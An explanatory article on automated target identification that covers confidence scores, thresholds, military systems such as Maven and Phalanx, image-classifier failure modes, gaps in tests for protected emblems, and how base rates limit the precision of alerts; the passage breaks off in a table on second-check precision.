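# Automated target identification: justification before action and accountability for misclassification

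## What does an automated target identification system tell the person who acts on it?

Automated target identification uses software to label what a sensor has picked up, so that a person or a machine can act on the label. The practice is nearly as old as radar. Radar operators learned to recognise a vehicle by the sound of the returning signal before engineers wrote programs to do the sorting. Most of those programs now rely on machine learning, so engineers fit them to large collections of labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a tank or a face looks like. Armed forces use them to search drone video and satellite images. Police forces match faces against collections of photographs, schools connect their cameras to gun-detection software, and carmakers sell vehicles that brake when the software labels something a pedestrian.

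The labels that automated target identification systems assign are often right but sometimes badly wrong, and a wrong label can lead to someone missing a flight or being hit by a missile. Much of the argument about these systems concerns what people should establish before they act on a label, and who is accountable when the action was a mistake. Both questions depend on what information a label contains, and it contains less than it appears to.

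### From the sensor to the action

An automated target identification system might start with one frame of video from a drone above a country road. In a step engineers call detection, the software searches the frame for regions that seem to hold an object and draws a box around each. A program called a classifier then assigns the contents of each box to one of a set of categories that its builders fixed in advance. In this example, the four categories are truck, bus, tank and rocket launcher.

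The classifier computes a raw number for each category, which is higher the more the pixels resemble the training pictures in that category. A standard formula called softmax turns the raw numbers into shares that add up to 1 by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and dividing each result by the total. If the raw numbers are 4 for truck, 2 for bus, 1 for rocket launcher and 0 for tank, the shares are about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The classifier outputs the label "truck" and attaches 0.83 to it as the confidence score.

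A score of 0.83 for "truck" does not necessarily mean an 83% chance that the object is a truck. The scores must add up to 1 across the four categories, so the system labels even a combine harvester, which belongs to none of them, as one of the four. To find out whether labels with a score of 0.83 are right 83% of the time, people have to check them against known cases in the conditions where they mean to use the system. The gap between score and accuracy can be very large. According to Military Times, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force told Defense One in 2021 that an experimental targeting program had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. He blamed the training data. This is one officer's summary of one experimental program, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are, but it does rule out assuming that a score matches accuracy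 without checking.

Few systems report every detection. Whoever configures the system sets a threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert. The threshold affects the balance between false positives, where the system labels a harmless object or person as a target or threat, and missed targets, where it fails to flag a real one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test set holds 100 rocket launchers and 100 ordinary trucks. At a threshold of 0.5, the software flags 90 launchers and 20 trucks. At 0.9, it flags 60 launchers and 3 trucks, which means 17 fewer false positives but 30 more missed launchers.

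Every setting trades missed launchers against wrongly flagged trucks. The person who chose 0.9 decided how to weigh those two errors, perhaps months before the drone took off, and the analyst who sees the alert may not know what the setting is. How many alerts are genuine depends on both the setting and how rare launchers are on that road.

The alert then goes to an analyst who can look again, or straight to a machine that acts.

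### A truck, a rocket carrier, a lawful target

Even if an image classifier correctly labels an object as a truck, anyone thinking of destroying it also needs to know what people are using it for and whether they may lawfully attack it. The classifier addresses only what the object is. The same model of truck can carry rockets one day and flour the next, and if a tarpaulin covers the cargo, the two images may be indistinguishable. A classifier computes its output from the pixels, so identical pixels get an identical label and score. Information about what the truck is carrying then has to come from another source.

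Naming a classifier's category "rocket truck" or "hostile vehicle" adds no evidence about how people are using the vehicle. The output still reflects a resemblance to the pictures that the trainers filed under that name, but the label now appears to settle the vehicle's use, or even its legal status. Traces such as a launch rail, or repeated journeys between a depot and a firing position, are real evidence of use. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an account by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency of its own image-recognition work, mentions "unique behavior" as one basis for picking out objects. Such evidence comes from following a vehicle over time and comparing sources, and somebody still has to judge how much it proves about this truck today.

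On paper, military procedure keeps the questions separate. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's planning process step by step. Staff identify, locate and describe an object of interest and work out its function. A quality check covers the accuracy and age of the intelligence. Reviewers then validate the target by determining whether it is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. Before firing, operators must obtain "positive identification", which is confirmation that the object in front of them is the validated target. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, staff apply the same criteria faster and less formally.

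An image label can help at the start and end of this sequence, but the middle is harder to automate. Sari observes that software can help validate intelligence but cannot easily judge whether it is credible. Israel's Habsora system, for instance, reportedly checks whether a flagged telephone is at a particular address before it generates an alert. A match shows that two records agree, but not that the address is a military objective.

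A misclassification is a wrong label from a classifier. Misidentification is broader and means taking a person or object for something it is not, whether the error came from a classifier, a database or a human being. A strike can therefore hit the wrong thing even when every classifier works perfectly. After a US missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Military Times reported preliminary findings that pointed to outdated intelligence about the site. If those findings are right, the strike was a misidentification without a misclassification.

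### Maven and Phalanx

A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same definition.

The best-known decision-support system is the US military's Maven. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could watch it. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, describes the project's core function as finding and labelling objects in imagery and video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes two things the name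 now covers. Maven's target-recognition models produce the labels, and the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the company Palantir, shows people those labels together with radar, intercepted signals, maps and documents. US Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

A detected object appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen. According to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*, the system attaches confidence scores to potential targets. Analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user works in a single program to select a detection, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision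 to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

Time to strike, distance and fuel are facts about the weapon. A ranked list of ways to hit the truck adds no evidence that the truck is a target, even though it makes the case look more complete. The platform's other feeds can add such evidence, including information on where civilians are, if they are up to date and somebody looks at them.

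*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Pentagon officials who put the number of users above 100,000 and credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The figures for users and strikes do not include how many detections reviewers rejected or how many of the struck objects were correctly labeled.

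Little public information exists on how accurate these systems are. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. NGA lists models that "meet or exceed" human performance among the ways Maven has helped military commands, but gives no figure with the claim. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different dates or tasks. The 60% figure is also hard to use, because a single accuracy figure doesn't separate false positives from missed targets, and this one covers only what the object is.

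Labels may also be used for a purpose other than their original one. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, point out that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that its operators later used it for targeting, a change they call "intention creep". A false positive that once wasted a minute of an analyst's time can now be the first step towards a strike. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a change of function calls for a fresh legal review.

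Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that defends warships at close range. It has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty navies use it besides the U.S. Navy, which says it performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it has a manual override, so a crew can stop it, but nobody has to approve each burst.

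Navies can accept this largely because of what the gun shoots at. Sari notes that states have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, which are military by nature, in places where civilians are mostly absent. An anti-ship missile has no peaceful use, so once the system has identified one, little more is needed to establish how it is being used and whether attacking it is lawful. Identifying a truck leaves both questions open. Identification also settles less for Phalanx as its list of targets grows, since the current version can also engage helicopters, drones and small fast boats, which may belong to fishermen.

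Sari explains that operators of an autonomous weapon usually specify a target profile, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the system searches for matches. The person who activates the weapon is therefore acting on a category, and doesn't see how the system has classified any particular vehicle before the weapon fires.

The boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is disputed. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse related terms. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the American definition should include software that selects targets and directs weapons, even when the software is not part of a munition. The question is pressing because a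 presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Sari keeps the conventional view that at least one human decision separates a decision-support system from the use of force, but concedes that some systems may reduce that decision to pressing "confirm". An analyst who has ten seconds to assess a yellow box is not in a much better position than an operator who switched on an autonomous weapon and walked away.

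Some civilian systems report to a person, while others act on their own labels. A weapon-detecting camera sends an alert to a guard or a police dispatcher. Face-matching software compares two images and returns a measure of how similar they are. US federal agencies use it at airports and elsewhere, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Even a correct match establishes only who somebody is, not what they did. A car that brakes by itself is closer to Phalanx, since it acts on its own labels before the driver could review them.

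### Explanation, justification and accountability

Anyone about to act on the system's output needs a justification, meaning evidence and reasons that make it right to act on that output in the case at hand. Because a label contains little information, people often ask for an explanation of how the system arrived at it, which is different from a justification.

In another version of the drone example, the vehicle is a truck carrying drainage pipes to a building site. The classifier labels it "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.93, and an added tool shades the parts of the image that contributed most to the score. The shading falls on the row of long pipes on the truck bed. It is accurate, and the score drops to 0.10 when an engineer blanks out the pipes. The analyst now has a true explanation of why the software produced its label, but the label is wrong, and an attack would kill the man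 delivering the pipes.

The analyst lacked evidence about the truck, such as where it was loaded, what a second sensor shows, or whether anyone is building anything at the end of the road. Such evidence can justify an action without any explanation of the classifier's score. If a patrol has watched soldiers load rockets onto the truck, its report is equally strong evidence whether or not anyone can work out how the classifier reached 0.93.

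Explanations are still useful. Shading on the tubes gives the analyst something specific to check, while shading on empty road would be a reason to distrust the label altogether. Assaad and Dorsey want designers to build in explainability from the outset, and they consider models whose workings nobody can examine ill-suited to military decisions. They also insist that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets.

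Accountability means being obliged to explain an action and to bear its legal, professional or financial consequences. Commanders must therefore explain their own decision to fire, and "The software gave it 0.93 because of the tubes" explains only the software's output. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at US Central Command, told a panel in 2026 that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, will ultimately have to answer, Military Times reported. Applying that principle to the truck would require a record of the label, the score, the threshold and whatever else the analyst had looked at before the order went out.

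## Why do image classifiers confuse objects that look nothing alike?

Drainage pipes on a truck bed look something like launch tubes, so a person glancing at the picture might make the same mistake as the software. Image classifiers also make mistakes that few people would. Researchers have recorded classifiers labelling a toy turtle as a rifle, a school bus on its side as a snowplough and a dragonfly as a manhole cover, sometimes with a score close to 1.

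Image classifiers confuse objects that look nothing alike because of how they are trained. A training program feeds the classifier a picture, compares the output with the correct label, and slightly adjusts millions of internal numbers to bring the output closer to that label. After many repetitions, the classifier labels most of the training pictures correctly, but nothing in the training requires it to use the features a person would use. It can reduce its error by using any pattern in the pixels that tends to accompany the label, and some of those patterns have little to do with the object.

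### Texture and background

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard test pictures but fails when conditions change. Many shortcuts rely on the background. Most photographs of cows show grass, so grass is useful evidence for "cow" when the cows are in a field. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gave examples in which a commercial recognition service found cows in alpine pastures but missed them on beaches.

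Surface texture is another shortcut. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased towards Texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture point to different categories, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, chose it 22% of the time and usually labelled the cat an elephant.

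A classifier can sort most ImageNet photographs using only patches of fur, bark or painted metal, so it can do well in training while making little use of outlines. This helps explain why it can give the same label to two objects that look nothing alike to a person. A person compares their shapes, while the classifier's output may depend mostly on a surface pattern they share.

Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* found no good evidence for the decades-old story of an army program that seemed to spot tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. A similar problem has been documented in radar, though. For years researchers tested the recognition of armoured vehicles on MSTAR, a set of radar images that the US military collected in the 1990s, and the best classifiers scored close to 100%. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li,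 Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each region of an image contributed to the label and found that the classifiers relied partly on the ground around the vehicle. The ground differed from one type of vehicle to the next but looked much the same in the training and test images, so it helped classifiers pass the test but wouldn't help them identify a tank parked somewhere else.

### Unfamiliar angles and places

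Few photographs show a bus from underneath or upside down. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on such views by rendering computer models of 30 familiar objects at random angles and distances. Inception-v3, a Google classifier that recognised the objects in their usual poses, mislabelled about 97% of the random renderings. It labelled one school bus a punching bag with a confidence score of 1.0. Two other ImageNet classifiers failed on nearly all the same images, and YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs, failed on about three-quarters of them.

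Many of the random poses are ones a bus would never be in, so 97% is not the error rate to expect on the road. The result matters more for drones, whose cameras capture vehicles from above and sometimes after an explosion has tipped them over.

An odd pose is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it meets in use. Even a slight shift can lower accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on new photographs, gathered by following the original collectors' procedure as closely as possible. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) found that five people who had studied the 1,000 categories did equally well on the original and new photographs.

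The same thing happens with satellite images. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, trained a classifier to recognise 62 types of building and land use in satellite images taken before 2013. Its accuracy was about 60% on other images from those years, 53% on images from 2016 onwards, and 32% on the later images from Africa, the worst region. A system with tolerable average accuracy can therefore still fail in the region where it is meant to be used.

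Project Maven's engineers trained its software on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the footage didn't match the area where they first used it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) that the new area had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared in some of the videos. He considered the first five days in a new place essential for adjusting the software, so during that time analysts are working with labels from a system that its builders regard as unfinished.

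### A label for anything

An ordinary classifier must choose from a fixed list of categories, so softmax can give one of them a very high score even when the object belongs to none.

Suppose the list is tank, truck and bus. A picture of a tank produces the raw numbers 9, 5 and 4. Raising *e* to each of these gives about 8,103, 148 and 55, which total 8,306. The score for "tank" is 8,103 / 8,306, or 0.976.

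The camera then passes over a combine harvester, which doesn't look much like anything on the list. The raw numbers are low, at 1 for tank, −3 for truck and −4 for bus. Raising *e* to each of these gives 2.718, 0.050 and 0.018, which total 2.786. The score for "tank" is 2.718 / 2.786, which is 0.976 again.

The scores match because each raw number for the harvester is 8 lower than the corresponding one for the tank. Subtracting 8 from every raw number multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by *e*⁻⁸, so the result doesn't change. Softmax preserves the differences between the raw numbers but discards their overall level, and here the low level was the only sign that the harvester fitted nothing on the list. An analyst who sees 0.976 can tell that the object resembled a tank much more than it did a truck or a bus, but not whether it resembled a tank at all.

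Raw numbers for unfamiliar objects aren't always low, either. Training sets boundaries between categories but no outer limit on any of them, so an input unlike any training picture can still fall far inside one category's region. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, proved a version of this for a common type of classifier. For almost any input, multiplying its values by larger and larger numbers makes the top score approach 1. Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so the proof does not apply directly to photographs.

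An earlier experiment had shown the effect with displayable images. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used a computer to generate images that mean nothing to a person and gave them to an ImageNet classifier. The median confidence score for one family of these images was 88%. The classifier labelled a pattern of yellow and black stripes "school bus". When the researchers retrained the classifier with an extra category for meaningless images, the median score for newly generated ones fell to 12%. A classifier of handwritten digits retrained in the same way still gave near-certain labels to new patterns.

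A "none of these" category therefore helps most with the kinds of unusual object its builders thought to include. The builders of a gun detector have little reason to think of crisp packets, and in 2025 a school's system raised an alert over one. Some detectors score each category separately instead of using softmax to divide a fixed total among them, so every score can be low at once. This would help with the harvester in the example above, but not with an unfamiliar object that happens to produce a high raw number. Engineers can also adjust the scores to match measured accuracy or let the software decline to answer, but they still need test cases that resemble what the system will encounter in use.

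### The turtle and the rifle

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern designed to mislead the classifier Inception-v3. They photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. It correctly labelled an otherwise identical turtle without the pattern, although a person would plainly recognise both as turtles.

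Researchers call an input like this an adversarial example. The turtle showed that the effect can survive a change of angle or lighting, though only for one classifier whose inner workings the researchers knew in full. There had been reasonable doubt about this because most earlier examples were digital images. The result is weak evidence of how often classifiers make such mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them, because a pattern like this doesn't arise by chance.

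Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a link between shortcuts and the tiny changes to pictures that make classifiers mislabel them. They altered pictures so that a classifier gave each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then filed each picture under that label. To a person, the collection looks like nonsense, with dogs filed under "cat" and ships under "frog". They trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs in ten categories. It got 63% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

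The new classifier could only have learned this from the tiny changes, so they must contain patterns that people can't see but that go along with cats and frogs in ordinary photographs. On this account, a classifier misled by an invisible pattern is still working as it was trained to. It is using evidence that worked throughout its training, but somebody has placed that evidence on the wrong object.

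### What newer models have fixed

Classifiers of the late 2010s also failed on some ordinary photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2021) collected 7,500 unaltered photographs of things in 200 ImageNet categories, keeping only those that ResNet-50 misclassified. Another classifier, not used in the selection, got about 2% right. The dragonfly misclassified as a manhole cover comes from this work. Because the researchers chose the photographs for their difficulty, the 2% shows that different classifiers share the same weaknesses, but not how common such photographs are.

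Much of that weakness has gone. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP and an older classifier each scored 76% on the standard ImageNet test. On the photographs collected by Hendrycks and colleagues, the older classifier scored 3% and CLIP scored 77%. Evidently, fewer photographs are unfamiliar to a model trained on a far more varied set of pictures.

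CLIP also had a weakness that the older classifiers lacked: writing in an image could mislead it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and the model labelled the apple an iPod with a score above 99%.

Classifiers have also come to rely less on texture. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) tested a very large classifier on the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. The classifier labeled them by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for humans and 22% for ResNet-50.

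Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison between Humans and AI at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses*, found that people recognised rotated objects very well, while most of the classifiers and vision-language models (models that take in pictures and text and answer in words) did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. Google's Gemini was the exception and did well. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy dropped to about the level of the classifiers. Their advantage on odd poses therefore depends on having time to look, which an analyst with a queue of alerts may not have.

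Vision-language models have also shown a failure that resembles the old dependence on background. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with a fifth leg or a three-stripe logo with an extra stripe, and asked them to count the legs or stripes. The models averaged 17% correct, mostly because they gave the usual number instead of the number shown. Removing the background raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Developers have since replaced those models, so the 17% describes mid-2025. This type of error would matter in target identification, where an unusual detail, such as a stretcher in a truck when most trucks carry ammunition, may be the most important one.

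Deliberate deception remains harder to prevent. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to resist small malicious changes to tiny pictures in ten categories. After a decade of work on this task, one of the simplest in the field, the classifier set a record with 74% accuracy under attack, while people got about 90% of such pictures right.

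Radar and infrared recognition have seen less of this progress, partly because there is no public set of 400 million captioned radar images to train on. Real infrared pictures of tanks are so scarce that engineers often train on synthetic ones. A tank's infrared appearance also changes within a single day, and a tank that has just driven up a hill looks different from the same tank with a cold engine. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, released more than 190,000 radar images of 40 types of vehicle, about ten times as many images as MSTAR, and tested 15 recognition methods on them. Accuracy fell when the scene, viewing angle and radar settings changed between training and testing, so near-perfect scores on MSTAR had made radar recognition look more reliable than it was.

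Evidence from the field comes mostly from interviews. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His figure is an estimate for his own kind of drone, and camouflage would lower a human observer's success too.

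Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, gave a similar account of American drones. She says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones the Pentagon has been developing for a possible war with China. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025. But spray on the lens of a small unmanned boat could make the software lose track of a ship, Manson said in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). She also blames late delivery, bureaucratic rivalry and the difficulty of fitting the software to many different drones.

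Manson's sources expected to accept more errors at sea than in a city, because a miss at sea hits water. That argument holds only if civilian vessels have had the time and warning to leave.

### Where Maven's 60% comes from

Two separate measurements, made years apart, have produced the figure of about 60% for Maven's accuracy.

Government Executive reported the earlier one in December 2017. Maven's software was labelling people, cars and types of building in video from ScanEagle, a small drone, at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. The software was right about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80% just over a week in, after six rounds of adjustment.

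According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, special operations troops in Somalia found Maven's software useless in its first months and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Part of their irritation, according to Hendrix's interview with Manson, was that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so the box around an object flickered on and off. In a hypothetical video with 30 frames a second, software that recognised a truck in 60% of frames would leave the box out of 12 frames every second.

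The accounts name different places and may describe different trials. The team that built the system reported the 80% figure a few days after making the adjustments, while the complaints came from people trying to use the system during operations.

Military Times took the later 60% from Bloomberg and repeated it in 2026 as a figure for objects in general. York (2024), in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent that summarises American press reports, also credits Bloomberg, but gives the figures for tanks only. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60% and dropped to 30% in snow. By 2026, the reported condition had also widened from snow to bad weather in general.

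As York words it, the soldiers would fail to identify 16 out of 100 tanks and Maven would fail to identify about 40, or 70 in snow. These figures measure missed targets and don't show how often the software labels a tractor as a tank, which is the error that could get a farmer killed. The Somali figure is vague but more relevant to that error, because it concerns the share of detections that were wrong. Neither Military Times nor York gives the number of images, the date of the test or how long the soldiers had to look.

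The poor result in snow fits what Manson told Bateman about the early weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Maven's software had started out on drone video from Middle Eastern wars and was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the software overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and it began to find objects. This looks like ordinary distribution shift followed by the usual remedy of retraining on new data, though nothing published shows that the 30% figure dates from those weeks.

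*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews conducted between June 2023 and February 2024 with members of the 18th Airborne Corps, the army formation that did most to develop Maven for targeting. Soldiers recalled noticing that the software still worked but performed less well as the weather changed. They went back to the developers, who improved it across different conditions. The corps and its contractors ran a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback, so a performance figure from early 2024 could describe software that they had replaced several times by the end of that year.

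The accuracy of Maven's labels in 2026 is not publicly known. CSIS writes that by all accounts the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but that judgement covers the whole platform, which can become much faster without its labels becoming more accurate. The 60% figure is therefore best quoted with the caveats that it applies to tanks, that it was reported by April 2024, and that accuracy was much worse in snow.

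Soldiers are better than the software at identifying tanks, but they miss things that it finds. Kraus recounts that during a live American raid in Somalia, Maven's software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This was the same early software whose detections were mostly wrong.

### Are protected emblems missing from the data?

The laws of war protect people and vehicles that carry the red cross, red crescent or red crystal. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* claims that these emblems and the logos of aid organisations "appear to be absent" from the data used to train military models, or that the models treat them as background noise. It adds that military testing therefore does not check whether the software recognises them.

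The first part is an inference, because the article names no dataset that was examined and no test that a system failed. It argues that most battlefield data comes from the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine, that this data consists largely of combat and lawful targets, and that engineers train targeting software mainly to detect threats. That makes a shortage of ambulances in the training data plausible. Armed forces keep this data secret, so outsiders can't confirm the shortage or rule it out.

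Elsewhere, the article's suspicion of software goes further than the evidence supports. American forces struck a car in Kabul in 2021, and Israeli forces struck one in Lebanon in 2023, after people had loaded water containers into them. According to the article, there is a "very real possibility" that software matching old patterns of car bombs helped select these targets, although outsiders cannot know. Kraus writes that Maven played no part in the Kabul strike.

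The claim about testing is better supported. According to Just Security, the US Department of Defense does not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether it does. A system could therefore go into service without being tested for this, although such tests may still take place.

If a classifier's list of categories includes "truck" but not "ambulance", it will label a marked ambulance as a truck, perhaps with a high score, and the output will not show the cross on its roof. Aid convoys also share features with military ones. Just Security points out that aid workers often travel in organised columns and armoured vehicles, use secure compounds and communicate a great deal, and that many carry their own organisation's logo instead of a protected emblem. A classifier that relies on such features has little basis for distinguishing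 the two.

Adding emblems to the training data would solve only part of the problem, since the sensor also has to pick up the emblem. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a cross one metre wide is about three pixels across. A thermal camera records heat and may not show red paint at all. In those cases the only protection is information from another source, such as convoy routes that aid organisations have sent to the armed forces.

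A Just Security article proposes pass-or-fail tests in which software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also wants commanders to confirm before deployment that a system has been checked against the aid organisations and civilian conditions in their area. A useful test would show the software the same vehicle with and without the emblem, at the distances and in the weather in which the military expects to use it. The article acknowledges that an enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, but the law forbids that, and the military still needs to test whether the software can detect the cross on a real ambulance.

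## How likely is a flagged target to be a real one?

To estimate how likely a flagged vehicle is to be a launcher, an analyst needs to know both the classifier's error rates and what share of the vehicles on the road are launchers. If that share is very small, most of the alerts from a good classifier can be false, even if engineers have tested it in the right place and weather and know its error rates exactly.

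### Fifty launchers among 10,000 vehicles

In an invented example, a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are rocket launchers. The base rate, or the share of real targets among everything the system looks at, is 0.5%. The classifier flags 90% of the launchers (its detection rate) and 2% of the other vehicles (its false-positive rate).

It therefore flags 45 of the 50 launchers and 199 of the 9,950 other vehicles. Only 45 of the 244 flagged vehicles are launchers, so an alert has about an 18% chance of being right. Engineers call this share precision. With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the formula is:

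precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Precision is low because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to almost 200 times as many vehicles as the 90% detection rate. This doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The classifier is right about 9,796 of the 10,000 vehicles, so its makers could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.5%. The problem also wouldn't show up on a test set with 5,000 launchers and 5,000 other vehicles, where the same classifier would flag 4,500 launchers and 100 other vehicles, for a precision of 98%.

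Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen launcher above a randomly chosen ordinary vehicle. This area stays the same as launchers become rarer, but precision falls. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) draws this contrast from earlier work on ROC summaries. Courts have a similar problem with software that flags defendants as likely to be violent. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the major studies of pretrial risk tools typically report the area under the curve but rarely report the precision of the flags that judges receive.

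People tend to overlook base rates even when they have the numbers. In a well-known question, a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill, because even a test that catches every case flags about 50 healthy people for each sick one. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) studied this mistake among students on an introductory machine-learning course and describes a known remedy, working with counts of people instead of percentages.

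To reach 95% precision at the same detection rate, the launcher classifier could wrongly flag only two or three of the 9,950 other vehicles, or about one in 4,200. The researcher Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that software for detecting intruders on computer networks has the same problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, reported that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around one in 100, and that the rare exception achieved one in 1,000. In the launcher example, those rates would give a precision of 31% and 82%, respectively.

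Precision can also change while the software stays the same. If an air force destroys half of the launchers, the next 10,000 vehicles will yield about 22 correct alerts and still about 199 false ones, so precision falls to 10%. Extending the search to quieter roads also lowers precision, while searching only where other intelligence suggests launchers are hidden raises it. Nobody knows the base rate exactly. If the road held 10 launchers instead of the estimated 50, precision would be about 4%.

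A reported "error rate" is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator. Journalists reported a 10% error rate for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. That figure would be far worse if it were a share of all the harmless people screened than if it were a share of the people marked.

### A second check

Checking the flagged vehicles again can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a second program with the same error rates as the classifier examines all 244. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, it will on average confirm 40.5 of the 45 launchers and 3.98 of the 199 other vehicles. Precision rises to about 91%, but the second program misses another four or five launchers.

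If the second program instead repeats half of the classifier's false positives, it confirms 99.5 harmless vehicles, and precision is only about 29%.

| Share of the classifier's false positives that the second program repeats | Harmless vehicles still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 3.98 | 91% |
| 10% | 19.9 | 67% |
| 50% | 99.5 | 29% |
| 90% | 179.1 | 18% |

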